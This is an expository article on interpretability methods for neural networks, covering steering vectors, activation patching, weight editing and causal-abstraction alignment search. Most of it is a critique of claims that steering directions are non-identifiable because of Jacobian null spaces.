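# Non-identifiability of causal mechanisms from interventions on neural network representations

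## Changing a network's internal state and asking which mechanism was responsible

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher alters some of the numbers that a trained network computes between its input and its output, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and records the effect on the output. When the output changes in the expected way, the researcher often concludes that the altered numbers belong to the mechanism behind the behaviour, meaning the internal causal process that produces the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

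The conclusion that a particular mechanism was responsible needs more support than it usually gets. Two different accounts of how a network works can predict the same result for every intervention that anyone has carried out, and then the experiments can't determine which account is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Whether interventions on a network's internal state make its mechanisms identifiable depends heavily on what the researcher changed and what the researcher wanted to know.

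### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. BERT, an early and small transformer, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent model from Meta, has 32 layers and longer vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, internal state or representation.

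Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector for a pronoun can pick up information about the noun it refers to. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts leave the incoming vector in place and add their own output to it. If hₖ is the activation after layer k, aₖ is what the attention part adds and mₖ is what the MLP adds, then

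hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and, going all the way back to the initial vector h₀,

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ).

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. (The survey's equations, like the ones above, leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

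Later layers take the sum as their input, so anything a researcher adds to hₖ can affect everything downstream of it. Nobody can tell from the vector alone which layer contributed which part.

### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more formally, for example "I would be grateful if you could send the document" instead of "just send it over".

The simplest method is to add a fixed vector to the activation:

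h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied this formula at the middle layer of a Llama model and a Qwen model, for formality and four other traits. They measured the result with separate classifiers, which rate a text for the trait on a scale from 0 to 1.

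There are several ways to obtain v. Venkatesh and Kurapath wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair high in the trait (x⁺) and the other low (x⁻), and took the average difference between the activations:

v = (1/50) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

This is the difference-of-means method. Averaging cancels accidental differences within pairs but keeps all the systematic ones, which can include features that accompany formality, such as longer sentences or business-letter vocabulary. An earlier version of the method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts and added the resulting vector at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and added the vector at every position after the prompt.

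A second method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, called the first principal component. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed this direction for each trait from the same prompts. The method does not use information about which prompts were formal, so it recovers formality only to the extent that formality dominates the variation in the sample.

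A researcher can also train the vector by gradient descent, which means starting from an arbitrary v, running the model with v added, measuring how far the output falls short of the target, and adjusting v in small steps that reduce the shortfall. Barez and colleagues note that this is more flexible than the closed-form methods but takes considerably more computation. A difference of means describes how the network's own activations differ between two kinds of text, whereas a trained vector can be any vector that brings the output close to the target. A linear probe falls between the two. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property such as formality from activations, and its weights can also serve as a steering vector.

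The opposite operation removes a direction. Let u be v rescaled to length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far the activation extends along u, and subtracting exactly that much gives

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

This is called projecting out u. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. A milder variant replaces the component with its average over many inputs instead of with zero. Researchers call all such removals ablation, whether they remove a direction, a neuron or a whole layer's contribution. A vector can pass one test and fail the other, because adding v tests whether more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, while projecting it out tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour.

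### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation in a network with one the same network produced on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on a formally worded request and stores the activation at layer 16 and the last token. The researcher then runs the model on a casually worded request and overwrites the activation at the same layer and token with the stored one. If the reply turns formal, the difference between the two activations was enough to make it formal.

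Barez and colleagues give the general formula. For a set of components S and an input x,

effect of S = M(x) − M(x with S set to its reference value),

where M is some number computed from the output. For formality M could be the logit of "Sincerely" minus the logit of "Cheers" at the end of an email. The reference value usually comes from a second run on a modified input, although some researchers use zero or an average.

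S can be large or small. In whole-state patching, S is the entire activation at a site, so the researcher has nothing to learn or choose beyond the site. S can also be one attention head (attention consists of several heads working in parallel), a single neuron, or a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Network Representations*, point out that patching neurons is a special case of patching subspaces in which the chosen directions are the coordinate axes.

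A component can feed many others, which limits what ordinary patching can show about the route an effect takes. Suppose a head in layer 5 supplies information to a head in layer 9 and an MLP in layer 12. Overwriting the layer 5 head's output affects both. Path patching changes only what passes along one connection, such as the copy that the layer 9 head receives, and leaves the other unchanged. Researchers use path patching to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections proposed to carry out a behaviour. An automated method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. It deletes every connection whose effect on M falls below a chosen threshold, and the remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

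### Editing weights

Steering and patching last for a single run. A researcher who wants a permanent change can edit the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced and that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights of a layer form matrices, and the simplest non-trivial edit to a matrix W is a rank-one edit:

W′ = W + abᵀ,

where a and b are vectors, and abᵀ is the matrix with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. The effect on an input x follows in one line:

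W′x = Wx + (b·x)a.

The edited layer outputs what it did before, plus the vector a multiplied by the number b·x. This is the steering formula with a as v and b·x as α, except that the strength now varies with the input. If b·x is about the same for all inputs, the edit behaves like an ordinary steering vector. If b picks out a pattern that appears only when the text mentions a certain person, the edit has no effect on other text. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) uses this second kind of edit to change a single stored fact, and MEMIT extends it to many facts at once. Both use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which MLP to edit.

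Projection also has a counterpart in the weights. Replacing W with W − u(Wᵀu)ᵀ prevents the layer from adding anything along u. This is also a rank-one edit, with a = −u and b = Wᵀu, but it affects only one layer. To reproduce the effect of projecting u out of the residual stream everywhere, a researcher would have to make the same kind of edit to every part of the network that adds to the stream.

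### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The methods so far test whether some part of a network matters to the output. A more ambitious project, based on the theory of causal abstraction, is to show that the network carries out a particular algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that any algorithm can be written as a causal model, and so can a neural network. A causal model here is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network is the low-level model, with a huge number of variables, and the algorithm is the high-level model, with a few variables that people can understand.

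Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can inspect every weight. They still lack a simpler description that the network's internals support.

To compare the two models one needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the algorithm. Given such a map, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the outcome. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention, carries it out on the algorithm, and runs that. Writing τ for the translation,

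τ(network with intervention I, run on x) = algorithm with intervention τ(I), run on τ(x),

and this has to hold for every input x and every intervention that has a translation.

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on the base but sets one variable to the value it has on the source. The resulting output is easy to compute in advance for the algorithm, but the researcher has to run the network to find its output.

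Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

H₁ = x₁cos 20° − x₂sin 20° and H₂ = x₁sin 20° + x₂cos 20°,

and its output is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, which counts as True when it is above zero. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then returns V₁ AND V₂. A natural first guess at the alignment is that H₁ holds V₁ and H₂ holds V₂.

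Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap V₁. In the algorithm V₁ becomes 1, V₂ stays 1, and the answer is True. The network's runs look like this:

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with H₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with Y₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

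Copying H₁ gives False, so the first guess fails. The trouble is that each neuron mixes the two inputs. The last row uses rotated coordinates that undo the mixing:

Y₁ = H₁cos 20° + H₂sin 20° and Y₂ = −H₁sin 20° + H₂cos 20°.

Trigonometry shows that Y₁ equals x₁ and Y₂ equals x₂. The base has Y = (0, 1) and the source has Y = (1, 1). Copying Y₁ from the source into the base gives Y = (1, 1). Rotating back gives the H values in the last row, and the network now matches the algorithm.

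Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs whose output matches what the algorithm predicts. The toy network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which gives sixteen swaps of the first variable. With Y₁, all sixteen match, so the IIA is 100 percent. With H₁, which is a mistaken alignment, all but the pair in the table match, so the IIA is still 94 percent. A network that always answered False would score 75 percent, because the algorithm returns False in twelve of the sixteen cases. An IIA figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial or mistaken alignment would score on the same task.

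In the toy network the right rotation was known in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the method that Geiger and colleagues devised for learning one when it is not. It has three ingredients: a change of basis R, a selection D of some of the new coordinates, and a swap. If b is the activation on the base and s the activation on the source, the patched activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rb + DRs].

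The intervention rotates both activations, takes the source's values in the coordinates D selects and the base's values in the rest, and rotates the result back. If D selects every coordinate, then h′ = s, which is whole-state patching.

Training data for DAS come from the algorithm. For each base and source the algorithm supplies the output c that the network ought to give after the swap. DAS then adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise

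L(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, h′ᵢ),

where xᵢ is the base input of the i-th example and p is the probability that the patched network assigns to the required output. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Only the alignment changes. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates to swap, and usually tries several combinations.

The first serious test used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is True if "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy, then tested whether it computes the two equalities as separate intermediate results. With the best settings, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60. They also tested a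 rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the end. It scored about 0.5 in the same layer, which is chance on this task, so the method can return a negative answer. However, the scores come from the same data used to train the DAS rotation.

Their second test shows why even a perfect score needs interpretation. They took a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for the relation between the two words. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost cleanly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The network had stored the two words separately at that point, so swapping both of them also swapped the relation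 between them. The same decomposition failed on the equality network, where they looked for the identity of the first object.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply his scheme to interpretability and argue that researchers often state conclusions at a higher level than their evidence supports. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but formality would work equally well as an example.

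At the level of association, a researcher tests whether certain activations occur together with formal replies. They collect many prompts and replies and train a probe to predict the formality of the reply, y, from the activation, h. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), knowing the activation helps to predict the formality, so formality is decodable at that layer. The activation may still have no influence on the reply. For example, earlier layers might encode that the text is a legal letter, and that could separately affect both the activation and the wording of the reply.

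Evidence at the level of intervention shows how the replies change when a researcher changes the activation. Pearl's notation for this is p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher set the value and did not merely observe it. Steering, ablation, patching and weight editing all produce this kind of evidence. It rules out the explanation about the legal letter, because the prompt did not cause the researcher's change to the activation. According to Joshi and colleagues, such evidence supports the claim that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show whether this is *the* mechanism, or whether the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

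The third level concerns single cases. Suppose a model answered a particular email too casually. A counterfactual question is whether that reply would have been formal if the activation at layer 16 had been different. Such questions are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. With a neural network, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a single change, then observe the result. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their concern seems strongest for counterfactuals about concepts, such as how the model would have replied if it had represented the reader as a judge. To test that, a researcher must already know which change in the activation amounts to representing the reader as a judge, and this is usually what the study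 is trying to find out.

Pearl's general rule is that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. The rule concerns which kind of evidence a question needs, but it does not determine whether that evidence will narrow the answer down to one.

### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

We can tell whether evidence settles a question only if the question is stated as a quantity. Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term *estimand* for a quantity that, computed exactly, would answer the question. One example is the average change in the formality score of replies to business emails when v is added at layer 16 with strength 1. "Where the model does formality" does not define an estimand until someone specifies what measurement would settle it.

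An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose the only evidence about two numbers is their sum, which is 10. The pair 3 and 7 is then in the same equivalence class as the pair 4 and 6. The sum is identifiable, but more measurements of it would not identify the individual numbers. An additional assumption could. If there is good reason to think the two numbers are equal, for example, both must be 5. That answer is only as trustworthy as the assumption, so anyone claiming identifiability has to state what they assume.

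Equivalence also depends on the available measurements. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't reveal the difference, but a magnet does. For language models, Venkatesh and Kurapath distinguish a researcher who sees only prompts and replies from one who can also read and change the activations at one layer. The second has more ways to tell hypotheses apart, but far fewer than someone who follows the computation through all the layers.

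Venkatesh and Kurapath also give an exact definition for steering. Let F be everything the network computes from the steered layer onwards. Two vectors v and v′ are observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′) for every prompt x and every strength α.

A steering vector v is identifiable if the only vectors equivalent to it are rescaled copies of itself. Rescaled copies are allowed because 2v at half the strength is the same intervention as v. Whether other equivalent vectors exist depends on the null space, which is the set of directions in which an activation can change without affecting what the network computes from it.

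The definition is strict because it requires equality for all prompts and all strengths, and no experiment covers them all. In practice, a researcher tests a hundred prompts at a handful of strengths and scores the replies with an imperfect classifier. The set of vectors that the experiment fails to distinguish is therefore at least as large as the set that is equivalent under the definition, and probably larger.

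### Direction, site, pathway and algorithm

Suppose a researcher adds v at layer 16 and the average formality of the replies rises from 0.35 to 0.80 (invented numbers). People may draw different conclusions from this result because "the mechanism of formality" can refer to at least four things.

One is the direction v, a single line through the thousands of dimensions of layer 16. Someone who calls v "the formality direction" claims that the network itself distinguishes formal from informal text along this line, rather than along another line where changing the state would have produced an equally formal reply.

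The researcher also had to choose where to make the change. They chose layer 16, but there were 31 other layers, along with many token positions and weight matrices. Localisation is the claim that a behaviour or concept is held at a particular place in the network. Barez and colleagues remark that, in work on steering, localising usually means searching for the layer and position where the intervention is most effective. Finding the most effective place to intervene does not by itself show that the network holds its information about formality there.

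The pathway is the route by which the change at layer 16 reaches the output. When a user writes formally, the network produces a formal reply through some set of attention heads and MLPs. The added vector may act through the same components or through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The replies could look identical in both cases.

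Finally, a network could use different algorithms to set its register. It might first work out who the reader is and then choose a suitable register, or it might copy the register of the user's message phrase by phrase, without representing the reader. Interchange interventions are designed to test between hypotheses like these, which have different intermediate variables. How much researchers can learn from the test depends on how flexible an alignment map they allow.

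Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher could be right that layer 16 matters and wrong about the direction within it. Two researchers could agree on every component in the circuit and still disagree about what the circuit computes. When a paper reports finding the mechanism for some behaviour, it helps to ask first which of the four questions the claim is about.

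### From an effect to a mechanism

Experiments can provide very good evidence that adding v makes the replies more formal. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set a network's variables with perfect precision. Two runs with the same prompt and random seed differ only in the added vector, so any difference between the replies is due to that vector and its effects. The classifier may still respond to long words more than to formality, and a hundred business emails are a narrow sample of what people ask of a model. Such doubts are common to all experiments, and more prompts, human raters and comparisons with random vectors will reduce them.

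The claim that v is the mechanism of formality is about runs in which nobody added a vector, and it requires three conditions. First, the network's own activations must vary along v when it produces formal and informal text. Second, the later layers must respond to that natural variation as they responded to the added vector. Third, the variation must account for the formality of ordinary replies, rather than contribute only a small part of it. The rise in the score doesn't establish any of these conditions, but some can be tested directly. Measuring u·h on ordinary formal and informal prompts checks the first, and projecting u out gives evidence about the third.

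Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as a mechanistic explanation. They note that a steering vector may act on several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with the behaviour's usual causes. Under their fairly permissive definition, a direction is a feature for formality if its activation predicts formality and is causally relevant to it, though it may be only one of many internal representations associated with the concept. If the researcher in the example has checked that v also predicts formality, they may well call v *a* feature for formality. To call it *the* direction the network uses, they must also rule out the other vectors that would have raised the score just as much, which an experiment that tried only v does not do.

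## Many steering directions with the same effect

Testing a single steering vector doesn't show how many others would have worked as well. Linear algebra gives a reason to expect that a great many would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove this for a simplified network in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, and then look for the effect in two language models. The paper is a version of their *Non-Identifiability* study, with three traits instead of five. It is less clear how much of the proof carries over to a real language model, and the experiments settle less of that question than the two researchers suggest.

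### The null-space argument

A vector added at a middle layer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the logits, and together those layers form a complicated nonlinear function. For a small enough change, however, any smooth function behaves almost like a linear one. Write o(h) for the list of logits that the network computes from an activation h. Then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th logit changes as the j-th coordinate increases. To first order, steering with v therefore changes the logits by Jv per unit of strength.

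Suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Small changes along v₀ leave every logit where it was, and for any number β

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv.

So v + βv₀ has the same first-order effect as v. Each value of β gives one such vector, and these vectors all point in different directions unless v is parallel to v₀.

The vectors that J sends to zero make up its null space. The null space has dimension d − r, where d is the number of coordinates in the activation and r is the rank of J, the number of independent ways in which changing the activation can change the logits. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's illustrations, d is 4,096 and r is 3,200, which would leave 896 independent directions that a researcher could add to v without changing its first-order effect on the logits.

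### Three coordinates and two prompts

Suppose a toy model's activation has three coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens, "Sincerely" and "Cheers". On a first prompt, the Jacobian J₁ has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the first coordinate controls "Sincerely", the second controls "Cheers", and the third affects neither. The null space of J₁ is the line spanned by (0, 0, 1).

Steering with v = (2, −1, 0) raises "Sincerely" by 2 and lowers "Cheers" by 1. Steering with (2, −1, 3) has exactly the same effect. Vectors with this effect can point in very different directions. For example, (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, −5) are perpendicular, since 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) + 1·(−5) = 0. Moving either vector's last coordinate further from zero makes the two point in partly opposite directions.

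Suppose the third coordinate does matter on a second prompt, where J₂ has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Each pair of numbers in the table gives the changes in the logits of "Sincerely" and "Cheers".

| Vector added | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0) | +2, −1 | +2, −1 |
| (2, −1, 3) | +2, −1 | +5, −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | +1, 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |

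The second prompt's null space is the line through (1, 0, −1), which meets the first prompt's null space only at zero. Someone who observes the effect (+2, −1) on both prompts can therefore work out the vector, although either prompt alone leaves infinitely many candidates. If the vector is (a, b, c), the first prompt gives a = 2 and b = −1, and the second gives a + c = 2, so c = 0.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state that v₀ is undetectable only if it lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. They argue that more prompts do not help when all the prompts share a null space, and they illustrate this with prompts that all respond to coordinates 1 to 3,200 and never to the other 896. Whether real prompts share a null space is an empirical question, but the proof assumes that they do by using the same matrix J for every prompt. If the null spaces were unrelated, two prompts would be enough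 to identify v to first order with the dimensions in their example, because two randomly oriented 896-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space almost surely share only the zero vector.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four open models, on prompts ranging from Wikipedia articles to Python code. The Jacobians differed from prompt to prompt, and their average could look quite unlike any of them. The comparison was of the sizes of the hundred strongest effects, so the result makes a common null space less likely but doesn't rule it out.

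### Rescaling the vector and rewriting the weights

The length of v is one of two further ambiguities that do not depend on a null space. The definition of identifiability already excludes it by counting rescaled copies of v as the same vector.

The other concerns the weights. Suppose the layer after the steered one computes σ(Wh + b), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Choose any invertible matrix A, let the earlier layers output Ah in place of h, and replace W with WA⁻¹. Since

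WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv),

steering the rewritten network with Av gives the same result as steering the original with v. The equality is exact at every strength, with no linear approximation. It doesn't, however, give anyone a second vector to add to a given model, because the vector changes only if the weights change too. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, and regard the null space as the only part of their argument that matters for a model with fixed weights.

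The rewriting can change the cosines that researchers routinely use to compare steering vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If A doubles the second coordinate, they become (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6. So if every such rewriting were possible, two networks could behave identically even though a pair of steering vectors was perpendicular in one and not in the other.

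Transformers allow far fewer rewritings than the simple layer in the proof. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the same A must apply throughout the stream. Layer normalisation also divides each vector by a measure of its size, which rotations and reflections preserve but most other matrices change. Rotations and reflections also preserve cosines, so cosines between steering vectors in the same transformer are less arbitrary than the general argument implies. We still cannot infer what either vector does from their cosine.

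### Exact and approximate null spaces

The null-space argument needs r to be smaller than d, which the shape of the Jacobian does not guarantee. Venkatesh and Kurapath give round figures of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates for a typical model. A 50,000 × 4,000 matrix can have rank 4,000, and then its null space contains only the zero vector. With so many more rows than columns, one would expect full rank unless something in the network lowers the rank.

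They reply that the *effective* rank is much lower, because a model's outputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible outputs. The effective rank is the number of directions whose effect on the logits exceeds some small fraction of the largest effect, for instance one ten-thousandth. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about directions with no effect to one about directions with a very small effect.

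Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, report results that support the approximate version of the claim. They computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and measured effective rank, an entropy-based estimate of how many directions carry most of the effect. It was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. The all-layer figure was 5.9 for a Gemma model and about 42 for an OLMo model. The OLMo model's effective rank had been about 326 before training, so most of the narrowing was learned. For a vector added halfway through Llama, the effective rank is presumably between 6.7 and 436, which is still a small share of 4,096.

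The same measurements are evidence against an exact null space. Fernando and Guitchounts also report each layer's condition number, which is the largest factor by which the layer stretches a small change divided by the smallest. It is between about 100 and 1,000 in Llama's middle layers and reaches about a million elsewhere. These numbers are large but finite, so typically neither a single layer nor a sequence of such layers completely eliminates any direction. The final normalisation creates one near-exact exception. It discards the vector's size, so a small change that only lengthens or shortens the final vector leaves the logits almost unchanged. But the final vector points in a different direction on each prompt, so prompts do not share a null direction from this exception.

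When the null space is only approximate, the set of equivalent vectors has limits. Suppose v changes the logits by 1 unit and v₀, which has the same length, changes them by 0.001. Adding 10v₀ to v changes the result by 0.01, which no experiment on formality would detect. Adding 1,000v₀ changes it by as much as v does. The equivalent vectors therefore form a long but finite segment rather than an infinite line of exactly equivalent vectors. The segment's length depends on how small a difference the researcher can measure.

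Two other features of steering in practice shorten the segment further. First, researchers steer at strengths that work, which may be well beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate. Venkatesh and Kurapath list this as a limitation of their work. Second, attention carries the added vector's effect forward to later positions, so a direction that doesn't affect the next token may still affect one ten tokens later. Ostrow and colleagues use a separate Jacobian for each distance between the altered token and the affected one.

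### The orthogonal-vector experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for equivalent vectors for each of the five traits in both models. They started with the trait's difference-of-means vector v, then drew a random vector and subtracted its component along v, leaving a vector v⊥ perpendicular to v. They steered with v and with v + v⊥ and compared the trait scores of the resulting texts.

The comparison uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average d was about 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen text from the higher-scoring group would score higher than one from the other group only about 53 or 54 percent of the time, if the scores follow bell curves. The three-trait version reports averages of 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100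 for Llama, from ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts.

They also compared the vectors that two extraction methods produced for the same trait and found cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32. They conclude from all these results that typical steering experiments cannot identify a unique vector.

### What the experiments leave open

The objections in this part come from reworking the published figures, and not from a published reply to the paper.

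The null-space argument is about directions that have no effect, whereas v⊥ is a random direction. On average, (d − r)/d of a random vector's squared length falls in the null space, which is 22 percent for the earlier illustration's r = 3,200 and d = 4,096. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the share at 20 to 25 percent. The remaining 75 to 80 percent should change the logits, and in the Qwen model, adding the orthogonal vector moved them about as far as steering did. The two vectors are therefore not equivalent by the strict definition.

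To explain why the trait scores nevertheless stay about the same, Venkatesh and Kurapath compare v to a steady north wind and v⊥ to turbulence, which may have as much energy but does not push in any consistent direction. They may well be right, in which case the scores agree because random changes to the logits have little average effect on formality. This would happen even if J had no null space.

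The length of the added vector matters too. In the orthogonality test, v⊥ has length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. If v has length 10, then v + v⊥ has length about 10.05 and its cosine with v is 0.995. This vector is nearly a copy of v, so it should behave like v. In the three-trait version, the addition is sized so that v + v⊥ is about as long as v. By Pythagoras's theorem, this is possible only if the addition is small compared with v.

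If v and v⊥ have the same length, v + v⊥ lies at 45 degrees to v, so it is a different direction. But geometry then predicts some of the results, including the ratio near 0.71 that Venkatesh and Kurapath report in comparing the two interventions. The sum of two equally large, perpendicular changes is √2 times as large as either, so each is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 of the sum. The same holds for the changes in the logits if Jv and Jv⊥ are about equal in size and, like most unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly perpendicular. Two unrelated vectors would also give a ratio of 0.71, so this ratio is not evidence that they are equivalent.

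Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations, which describes the directions in which activations vary across prompts, rather than from the Jacobian. The two methods can give opposite results. In the three-coordinate model, suppose that activations vary widely along the third coordinate and never along the first. The covariance method would then classify (1, 0, 0) as a null direction, although adding it raises "Sincerely" on both prompts, and would rank (0, 0, 1), the true null direction on the first prompt, as the most active. Ostrow and colleagues use a two-dimensional counterexample to prove a closely related result, that a direction with a strong average effect on later layers may account for almost none or almost all of the variation in activations.

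The published null fractions also appear to contain an arithmetic error. A null fraction should be (d − r)/d, where r is the rank and d is 2,048 for the Qwen model and 4,096 for the Llama model. The reported fractions equal 1 − r/1,000, as if d were 1,000 for both models. With a rank of 800, for example, the reported fraction would be 20 percent, while the correct one is 61 percent for Qwen and 80 percent for Llama. The error does not exaggerate the paper's result, since correcting it would make the supposed null space larger, but the fractions are not usable as they stand.

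The paper also leaves unclear whether the vectors steered the models at all. Equivalence between v and v + v⊥ is interesting only if both make the text more formal than it would be without steering. No table in the paper compares trait scores with and without steering. The three-trait version plots formality at four strengths, including zero, but discusses only how closely the two curves agree, not whether formality increases with strength.

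That version also has a result that is hard to reconcile with successful steering. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with v⊥ alone, they measured 96 to 102 percent of the efficacy of v. If v⊥ were in the null space, it should have had no effect. If v represents formality, a random vector perpendicular to v shouldn't produce as much formality. The figures make sense if neither vector changed the scores much. If a text scores 0.60 with either vector, the ratio is 100 percent, even if the text would also have scored 0.60 without steering.

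Their own criterion for equivalence had two parts, a Cohen's d below 0.2 and a high correlation between the scores under v and v + v⊥. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.016 for humour in Llama to 0.414 for politeness in Qwen. Random sampling of the text lowers such correlations, so these low values don't prove a difference, but they don't meet the criterion either. Some comparisons in the five-trait study also exceeded the threshold for d, reaching about 0.7 both on prompts like the original ones and on prompts of a different kind. At 0.7, a text from the higher-scoring group would score above one from the other group about 69 percent of the time.

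A direct test would compute the Jacobians on many prompts, find the directions that least affect the output across all of them, and add those directions to a vector already known to steer. If the theorem describes real models, both the logits and the text should stay almost the same, while random additions of the same length should change the logits much more. Fernando and Guitchounts showed that computing exact Jacobians is feasible for an 8-billion-parameter model. Until someone runs this test, the best evidence for a large set of nearly equivalent vectors is the low effective rank they measured, not the similarity of the trait scores.

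### Cosines between vectors from different methods

The low cosines between extraction methods are evidence of non-identifiability only if both vectors steer the trait, and there is no comparison with unsteered text to show whether they do. One of the two methods, principal component analysis, does not use the trait labels, so its first component will follow topic if topic varies more than formality does. A principal component also has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same line, so a cosine of −0.54 could as easily have been +0.54 unless the researchers fixed the sign by some other rule.

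Methods that do use the labels sometimes agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition with the weights of a linear probe trained by logistic regression. The average cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. So two methods don't always produce dissimilar vectors. However, methods that start from the same labelled activations can also agree because they pick up the same accidental features of the data.

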